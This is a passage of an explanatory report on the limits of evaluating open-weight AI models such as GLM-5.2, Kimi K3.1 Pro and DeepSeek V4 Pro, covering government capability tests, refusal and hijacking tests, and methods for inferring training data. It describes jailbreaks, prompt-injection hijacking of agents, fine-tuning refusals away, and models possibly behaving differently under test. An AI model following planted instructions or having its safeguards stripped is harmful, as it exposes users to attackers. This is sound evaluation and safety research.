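# What Open-Weight Release Does Not Let Outside Evaluators See

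## What an open-weight release contains and what the developer keeps

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and each sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a neural network. Together with code to run them, they make up the trained model. A person who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately, examine its inner workings, train it further or remove its safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey written for governments, that a developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

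Many of the most widely used open-weight models come from China. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla count for August 2026 in which seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. Outside evaluators of such a model, such as Western government institutes, universities and non-profits, usually have no privileged access to the company behind it, so they work from the download. They can do a good deal with it that they can't do with a closed model, but it is one product of a long development process, and the developer keeps most of the others.

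### How developers make a model

Developers first gather text, code and images, clean them, remove duplicates and sometimes filter out material they consider dangerous. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of these examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned broad patterns from the data but has not been trained to answer users.

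Post-training shapes how the model answers, reasons and refuses. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human preferences or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly. Safety training uses the same techniques to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. These refusals are model-level safeguards, which are stored in the weights and so included in the download. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so by release they have a private record of earlier versions and test results.

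The developer builds a system around the model to turn it into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. System-level safeguards, such as filters, classifiers, account checks and usage monitoring, run on the developer's computers and are not released with the weights.

| Stage | What it leaves behind | What a typical open-weight release includes |
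|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Datasets, filtering rules, records of what the developer removed | At most a total size or a general description |
| Pre-training | Base model, training code, intermediate copies of the weights, logs | Sometimes the base model |
| Post-training, including safety training | Final weights, training tasks, scoring rules, discarded versions | The final weights |
| Testing | Scores, failures, incident records | A selection, in a model card or technical report |
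| Deployment | Filters, hidden instructions to the model, monitoring, usage records | Nothing, or a description |

GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, is a fairly typical open-weight release. Z.ai's release page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026), offers the 744 billion weights in two numerical precisions, with directions for running the model and training it further. It also links to a blog post and a technical report, though Z.ai wrote the report for an earlier model, GLM-5. The company, formerly known as Zhipu AI, released the weights under the MIT licence, a permissive licence common in open-source software (Zhipu AI, 2026). A download like this also includes configuration files, which tell the software how to assemble the weights into a working network.

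Almost nothing about the training data is public. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but has not released the texts. The chip company NVIDIA publishes a model card for GLM-5.2, a short document that describes the model, its uses and its limits. The card has separate entries for the size, collection, labelling and properties of the training data, and all four are marked "Undisclosed".

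Some developers publish more. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including code for faster computation and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). These materials help an evaluator run the model, and a technical report can explain a good deal about its design, but they do not let anyone inspect the training data or repeat the training.

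### Degrees of openness

Bengio and colleagues rank release options by openness, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models released in full. Three of these levels matter most for an outside evaluator.

At the lowest of the three levels of access, the developer offers the model only through an app or an API, a programming interface that accepts requests and returns answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a current example. The developer decides which version users get and on what terms, and may withdraw it. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) notes that such withdrawals make earlier findings impossible to replicate. Evaluators also can't be sure what they are testing. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) observes that an interface can hide content filters layered over a model and so distort how well the model seems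 to perform.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight successor to K3, in early November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Downloading a model's weights allows research that API access does not. Miller and colleagues examined 258 research papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds of use. Five were possible only with the weights, and two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly required them. Only prompting (sending inputs and studying outputs) did not, and the researchers who used closed models did almost nothing else. An evaluator of risk would miss fine-tuning and examining internals most. Fine-tuning shows what a model will do once somebody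 has trained its refusals away, and examining the internals is a way to look for behaviour that prompts have failed to bring out.

Permission to download a model is less useful to an evaluator who lacks the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running DeepSeek v3, a widely used Chinese model at the time, took eight high-end Nvidia chips costing at least $256,000, not including servers. Each of those chips holds 141 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, K3.1 Pro's weights alone would fill about twenty of them. Evaluators can rent such machines, but a small university group may still be unable to run an openly released model.

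Fully open releases disclose the most. Olmo 3, which the American non-profit Ai2 released in late 2025, comes with its training data, code, training logs, a technical report and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, gives this list, and The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that the main dataset contains six trillion tokens. With these materials, an evaluator can search the data for a particular passage or find the point in training at which an ability appeared. However, the larger of the two Olmo 3 models has 32 billion weights and K3.1 Pro has almost ninety times as many, so the best-documented models are not the ones whose capabilities most worry governments. In October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, an open set of tools for training larger models.

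People often call models on both upper rungs "open source", which Hall describes as imprecise shorthand because most developers withhold the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, acknowledges that weights alone do not allow anyone to reproduce a model's training.

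A developer can also offer public access to a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October 2026, with immediate access through the company's apps and API and a promise of the weights by 4 November. Z.ai did much the same with GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2. When the research firm SemiAnalysis described GLM-5.3 in August, its weights were still about two weeks from release. Until the weights are released, the public can use the model, but outside evaluators can only prompt it.

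### The four gaps

After a typical open-weight release, the developer keeps the training data and process, the hosted service, the models it has not released, and its internal safety findings.

An evaluator can observe a model's results with the weights alone, but might want the training data and a record of the training process to help explain them. These could show whether a high test score reflects skill or test questions that leaked into the training data, and whether the developer trained the model on the outputs of a competitor's model.

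The hosted service is the developer's own app or API, where the model runs with whatever filters and monitoring the developer adds. To assess what harm the service's users can do or suffer, an evaluator has to know what those filters and monitoring stop, but a copy of the weights on a government server runs without them.

Unreleased models include internal versions, discarded variants and any successor already in training. A government preparing for future risks needs to know about the strongest model a developer has, and the strongest published model gives only a lower limit on that model's capabilities.

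Internal safety findings are what the developer learned from its own tests, training runs and incidents, whether or not it published them. An evaluator who had them would know where to look for failures too rare to turn up in a short test, and could establish what the developer knew when it decided to release the weights.

Three of these gaps show up in the release of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the open release would not advance what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's figures from an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the older K3 33.3%. Outside evaluators can download the released model, but Moonshot keeps the removed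 material, the version trained without the cuts, and the in-house test.

The figures give a rare measure of how much an outside evaluator can miss. Anyone who took the released model as the limit of what Moonshot could build would have underestimated that limit by 9.5 percentage points on this test. The cuts also seem to have achieved rather little, since about five sixths of the improvement over K3 remained. But outsiders know this only because Moonshot chose to publish the numbers, and they cannot rerun the comparison. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training, in the form of reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Because the weights of both models are public, an evaluator can compare them and measure how behaviour changed, but cannot see the tasks and rewards that changed it.

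In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019. A Chinese institute that downloads them faces the same four gaps. OpenAI reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The institute can try the same experiment on its own copy, with its own data, but it cannot inspect the training data, the safeguards around ChatGPT, OpenAI's unreleased models or the full record behind the reported result. It is probably worse off in one respect than a Western institute with a Chinese model, because OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, which makes gpt-oss a poorer guide to what OpenAI can build than K3.1 Pro is to what Moonshot can.

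### Claims about a model, a service and a developer

Reports on open-weight models often run together claims about a file, about the service that people use and about the company behind both. An invented case shows the difference. Suppose that an evaluator downloads a model named Heron and sends it 100 requests for help in breaking into computers, and that the model complies with 40. Three sentences might then appear in the evaluator's report:

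- "The Heron weights complied with 40 of 100 requests for help with a break-in."
- "Users of the Heron app can easily get help with a break-in."
- "Heron's developer is careless about cyber misuse."

The test directly measured the claim about the weights. Readers may still doubt the choice of requests, the settings or the grading, but anyone with the same file can settle those doubts by repeating the test.

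The sentence about the app also assumes that the app runs the same weights with nothing added. A filter would lower the rate of compliance, while a different version of the model or a hidden instruction could raise or lower it. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested downloaded weights for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Tests of a hosted model can likewise be a poor guide to the weights. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor that examined Kimi K3, cautions that some of its figures on refusals and knowledge reflect the hosting provider's behaviour as well as the model's. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". If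 so, findings about the weights are becoming a weaker guide to how the app behaves.

The test is weak evidence that the developer was careless. The company may have put its main protections in the app. It may have found the weakness itself and judged that other free models already offered the same help, or it may never have looked. The forty compliant answers are consistent with all three possibilities. They do establish that the company irrevocably released a model that complies with such requests when run without a filter, and a critic may fairly hold that against the company. Whether it was careless depends on what its staff knew and considered, which is part of the internal safety findings.

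The evaluator would have to treat a claim about the developer's abilities differently. If Heron wrote a working exploit during the test, that one example would be enough to show that the developer can build a model that writes one. If Heron failed, the evaluator could not conclude that the developer lacks this ability, since the company may be running a stronger model on its own machines.

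## Running tests on the downloaded weights

CAISI has published accounts of its tests on two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July. The accounts show how an evaluator gets from downloaded weights to results, and where the work can go wrong. Most of the mistakes lower the model's score, so a careless test tends to make a foreign model look weaker than it is. For a government worried about misuse, that is more dangerous than overestimating the model.

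### Setting up the model

For both evaluations, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of querying the developers' APIs. Z.ai offers GLM-5.2's weights at either 16 or 8 bits each, so CAISI had to choose between them. The 8-bit version takes up about 744 gigabytes instead of nearly 1,500, so it fits on six high-end chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, rather than eleven. However, every weight is rounded, which can make a model slightly worse. CAISI chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to use it to serve customers.

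CAISI then used the developers' recommended settings for how much text the models can consider at once, how long their answers can be, how randomly they choose each token, and what instructions they receive before the user's request. It also set both models to reason for as long as they could before answering, and followed the developers' advice on handling reasoning from earlier in a conversation.

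A wrong setting may lower a model's score without producing an error message. To catch such faults, CAISI reran tests for which the developers had published results. With GLM-5.2 it reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. With V4 Pro it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. This is a good check, because almost any serious fault would have lowered the scores. But both tests consist of self-contained questions, so they could miss a fault that appears only when the model uses software tools over hundreds of steps. Z.ai published no results for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so CAISI had no developer scores to check its set-up against in the areas that most concern governments.

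### What the capability tests found

In some of CAISI's benchmarks, the model answers a question and a program marks the answer. Others test the model as an agent that can run commands on a computer. For these, CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models. The model reasons about what to do, issues a command, reads the output, and repeats these steps until it finishes or uses up its budget.

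ExploitBench, one of the agent tests, comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, the patch that fixes it, and 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen flags record how far it gets, from causing a crash to running code of its choice. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57.2%. CAISI had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests so that blocked requests would not hide what the models could do.

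| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for known browser flaws | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solving hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
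| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The scores are all percentages from CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment. Depending on the benchmark, the Chinese models range from level with the American ones to far behind them. Every model scores close to the maximum in mathematics, so that test can no longer separate them. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and the "probably" seems right. Excluding hacking, both Chinese models were tested on seven of the same benchmarks. V4 Pro scored higher than GLM-5.2 on two of them, and none of the seven differences clearly exceeds the sampling error.

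On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked those on which V4 Pro did badly.

Much of the disagreement comes from a few tests. V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6 on CAISI's five science and mathematics benchmarks, which are all public. But it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and 46% to 63% on a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

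One explanation is that the training data included questions from public benchmarks. That can't be the full explanation, because V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited its model. In either case, an evaluator who only repeated the developer's benchmarks would have overestimated V4 Pro. Testing errors tend to lower a score, and this is the main exception.

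### Putting the scores on one scale

CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Given a table of which students answered which questions correctly, the method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability p that the model succeeds is

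p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI states abilities in points, and on the scale in its GLM-5.2 assessment, each 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

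V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a difference of 460. The ratio of their odds is 10^(460/400), or about 14. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI uses a rounded conversion in which the odds triple every 200 points, which gives a ratio between 12 and 13. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

The scale implies that GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task, but the gap in their success rates depends on the task's difficulty. Where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. Where V4 Pro succeeds 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 93%, and where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, 99%. On a benchmark of these three tasks, V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 85%. The odds ratio calculated from those averages is between five and six,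 although the ratio on each task is 14. Very easy and very hard tasks bring the averages closer together, which is partly why no raw score in CAISI's results shows a gap as wide as the scale implies. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, scores of 71% and 32% give an odds ratio of about five.

CAISI also uses the scale to estimate scores on tests it ran only in part. It ran V4 Pro on some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and estimated the full score of 32% from the fitted abilities and difficulties. But in using this method, CAISI assumes that one number can describe a model's ability across very different kinds of work. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics for V4 Pro, so a model that is strong in mathematics but cannot hack could score the same as a strong hacking model that is poor at mathematics. The separate cyber scale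 that CAISI fitted in its GLM-5.2 assessment is more useful for judgements about cyber misuse. On the overall scale GLM-5.2 resembled GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but on the cyber scale it resembled Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

### How a test can underestimate a model

Elicitation means choosing the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies on the model's download page. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Scores with the prompt were between 95% and 99%, so the drop was nearly the same in percentage points.

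The prompt contains no mathematical help, so the model probably lost marks more because of how it laid out its answers than because it couldn't solve the problems. A fall from 97% to 90% cuts the odds of success by a factor of 3.6, or about 220 points on CAISI's scale, which is more than the 199 points separating V4 Pro from Opus 4.6. An evaluator who made a comparable mistake in every domain could misjudge a model by several months of progress. CAISI avoided the mistake in mathematics because Z.ai had published the prompt, but evaluators don't have that help when the developer hasn't published its prompt.

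A small token budget can have the same effect. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens for each task in PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half that for SWE-Bench Verified. Output counts in full, new input counts at 23%, and all input, including text the model has already read, counts at 2%. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read ten million, 500,000 of them new, would use 615,000 weighted tokens. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to differences in instructions, agent design and token budgets.

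Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the same two models with larger budgets. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short hacking tasks, on which each model had five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5. When the institute raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model. So a tight budget does not seem to have distorted the comparison, at least on short tasks, though it may have lowered all the models' scores.

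For longer work, UK AISI uses simulated company networks. One of them takes 32 steps to complete, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The institute plotted progress against tokens spent to see whether a model was still advancing when its budget ran out or had got stuck long before. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5. The stall suggests that more tokens alone would not have helped much. UK AISI points out that it does not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan.

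Comparing models at equal token limits also ignores differences in price. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised rates, a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about seventy times. Repeated attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same place, but they could help a lot if it occasionally gets past it.

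The tools around a model may matter more than any of these settings. *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (Tencent, 2026) describes a system in which several specialised agents, all running GLM-5.2, analyse code, build exploits and check one another's work. The system solved 84.8% of the tasks (1,278 of 1,507) in CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. It had scored 84.0% with the older GLM-5.1, so changing the model made very little difference. Tencent does not give a score for GLM-5.2 with a plain agent, so readers cannot tell from these figures how much the system added. But an organised attacker could build something similar, and neither government institute tested anything like it. CAISI used a general-purpose agent, and UK AISI says it did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and so probably underestimates them slightly.

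A team without government backing can do much of the same work. Irregular, a security company, ran GLM-5.2 on machines of its own choosing and reported the results in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). The model did best on short technical tasks and solved three that required several stages of exploitation and a change of approach after an initial failure. It completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios or open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

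Zero successes could mean that a model is nowhere near succeeding or that it fails at the last step, so Irregular also looked at how far each attempt got. In many of the scenarios, GLM-5.2 finished its reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack before failing. This partial progress was a useful warning of what the next model could do. When Irregular later tested the successor, GLM-5.3, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

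Irregular placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability in the range of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with lower reliability. Three teams using largely different tasks therefore reached similar results, so a large error by any one of them is unlikely. Their agreement is better evidence of how GLM-5.2 compares with other models than of the most it can do, because if all three used fairly plain agents, they would all have missed the same hidden ability.

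### Testing refusals and resistance to attack

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would help with harmful requests. For cyber misuse, it wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. It tried them directly and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both cases. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker gained little even when one worked.

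GLM-5.2 behaved quite differently when CAISI gave it tasks to carry out. On ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without stating any harmful intent, it never refused in up to 300 messages. Its refusals seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the help could be used for. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. UK AISI reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests. In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

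CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards on, as the public gets them, but tested GLM-5.2 with nothing added. This comparison is right for assessing what a criminal could obtain, since a criminal can run GLM-5.2 at home but has to use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI. It is a poor way to judge which company trained its model to refuse more reliably, because filters may account for some of the American models' refusals.

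Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to remove refusals, and that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound. They measure how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone.

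The true value lies further above that bound on some tests than on others. A government can learn very little about a determined attacker from GLM-5.2's refusal of openly malicious requests, because the attacker can remove the refusal behavior. The ExploitBench score of 21.4% is a better guide. The model already cooperated fully on the ten tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, so a version without refusals would probably not have scored much higher.

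CAISI's hijacking tests are less vulnerable to this problem. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads while working for somebody else, such as an email. CAISI had GLM-5.2 work in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and planted 31 publicly known attacks there. For each combination of attacker's goal and hiding place, it selected the attack that had worked best on separate examples. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The victim of a hijacking is the person running the agent, who has every reason to leave the model's defences in place, so the released file's behaviour is a reasonable guide to what users will experience. However, an attacker can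 also download the file and practise on it in private for as long as necessary, which CAISI's automated search can imitate only within its budget.

These results are much better than CAISI's earlier ones for DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, September 2025) reports tests of three DeepSeek models. Agents based on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow planted malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The comparison with GLM-5.2 involves different companies and probably different attacks, so it cannot measure how much Chinese safety training has improved. It does show that evaluators should not assume a finding about one Chinese model applies to another.

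CAISI has continued this work. It assessed GLM-5.3 in September 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), and worked with its British counterpart on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### What evaluators can do only with the weights

An evaluator could run most of these benchmarks through an API, but would not know exactly what was producing the answers. Two laboratories that get different results from downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 can check that their files match and compare settings until they find the cause. With the same software and random seed, they can repeat a run almost exactly, although tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic may cause a long run to diverge.

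With the weights, an evaluator can also see the probability that a model assigns to every possible next token. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes this access in its definition of an open-weight model. It makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with a particular word of agreement. An evaluator with the weights can read that probability directly after a single request, while someone who sees only finished replies would have to send the request about a thousand times to expect to see the word once. The probability of a complete harmful answer is harder to measure because it depends on a long chain of tokens, but the evaluator can still see which requests come close to succeeding.

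Evaluators can also record the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers. They can record all of these numbers but can interpret only some of them. They can compare the activity during refusals with the activity during compliant answers, or look for signs that the model treats a test differently from ordinary use. UK AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on this kind of access. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

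Further training can help show what a poor score means. If a model fails at a task, an evaluator can train it briefly on similar examples and test it again. A sharp improvement suggests that the model already had most of the ability and the prompts had failed to bring it out. Casper and colleagues list tests on deliberately modified models, such as copies that no longer refuse, among the field's open technical problems, and argue that evaluators need them to judge the real-world risk of an open-weight model. Even these tests give only a lower limit on what the model can be made to do, because someone with better data or more computing power may later train the same weights to do more.

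## Working out what the model was trained on

GLM-5's 28.5 trillion training tokens come to about 114 terabytes of text, at roughly four bytes per token. The 8-bit weights of its successor, GLM-5.2, are roughly 150 times smaller, so they can't hold a full copy of that text, but they do hold traces of it. An evaluator can sometimes use these traces to establish that particular material was in the training data, but can hardly ever rule it out.

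### Looking for traces in the weights

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a developer trained a model on a given text. Pre-training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token that actually comes next, so a text from the training data should surprise it slightly less than a similar text from elsewhere. For a text of n tokens, the usual measure of surprise is the loss:

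L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Anyone with the weights can compute the model's loss on a text exactly. But clichés and simple prose have a low loss even if the model never trained on them, so a low loss is weak evidence by itself that the text was in the training data. In the strongest tests, evaluators correct for this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checking which group the model under test resembles.

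Membership inference tests work poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several tests on models of up to 12 billion weights whose training data was public, so every answer could be checked. Most of the tests barely beat guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained reference models for targets of up to one billion weights. In realistic settings, the test could pick the training text out of a pair less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A large model is usually trained on each text only a few times among trillions of tokens, so no single text changes the weights much. Reference models also become too expensive to train at scale. Nobody outside Moonshot can train dozens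 of copies of a model with 2.8 trillion weights, or knows what data to train them on.

Memorised passages are much stronger evidence. The evaluator gives the model the start of a passage and measures the probability that it continues word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that, for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. That takes an average probability of 98.6% per token, which is very hard to explain unless the text was in the training data, probably many times over. But the same model had memorised little of most other books tested. Models mainly memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so a document that appeared once usually can't be extracted, and a failed extraction is almost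 no evidence that the document was absent.

Post-training data may be easier to recover. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted models with the markers that normally open a user's turn and got back close variants of the examples used in post-training. Counting only near-exact text matches would have missed at least nine tenths of them. But the researchers needed the original data to recognise the variants, and a developer like Z.ai doesn't publish it.

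A model's vocabulary also gives clues about its training data. Before training, the developer runs a program that picks the vocabulary's entries, called tokens, from a sample of text. A long phrase gets its own entry only if it is common in that sample. Each entry has a list of weights, which training changes when the token appears. Lennart Finke examined these lists for OpenAI's open-weight model in *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025). About 900 of some 200,000 entries had unusually small weights, which suggests that they never appeared in training. Some entries with large weights were Chinese phrases from adult and gambling websites, so OpenAI probably had not filtered out all such text. The method cannot reveal much more, because 200,000 entries are a tiny summary of trillions of tokens of training data. OpenAI has also used nearly the same vocabulary since GPT-4o,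 so a strange entry may reflect text that the company collected for an older model.

Evaluators can also look for leaked test questions by comparing a model's scores on a public benchmark with its scores on new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems modelled on a popular set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower for some models, but hardly lower for the leading ones. The models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests leakage. The comparison is harder to interpret for frontier models. V4 Pro's weaker results on unseen benchmarks, for example, could come from leaked questions or from training on millions of exercises like the public ones.

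### What leaves no usable trace

None of these methods can recover the full mixture of training data. An evaluator might show that a model was trained on a certain chemistry textbook, but not whether chemistry made up 0.1% or 2% of its data, because different mixtures can produce models that behave similarly. The released file also contains no information about abandoned training runs.

Outside evaluators can see only the effects of reward signals and instructions to human workers. If a model refuses to discuss a certain virus, the developer may have told its annotators to prefer refusals, written an automatic scoring rule that favours them, or trained the model on answers from another model that refuses. Comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro does not identify Moonshot's rewards either, because many different rewards would have changed the model's behaviour in the same way.

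For risk assessment, the most important uncertainty is whether the developer removed dangerous material from the training data or the model has the knowledge and the tests failed to bring it out. Further training gives some evidence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the subject, and kept doing poorly through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Further training usually removes trained-in refusals much faster. Quick improvement therefore suggests that the model already had the ability, while slow improvement suggests that it lacked the knowledge. But slow improvement may also mean that the evaluator chose poor training examples, and this evidence comes from models hundreds of times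 smaller than K3.1 Pro. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so even a real gap in knowledge protects less when an attacker has the right documents.

### What DeepSeek discloses

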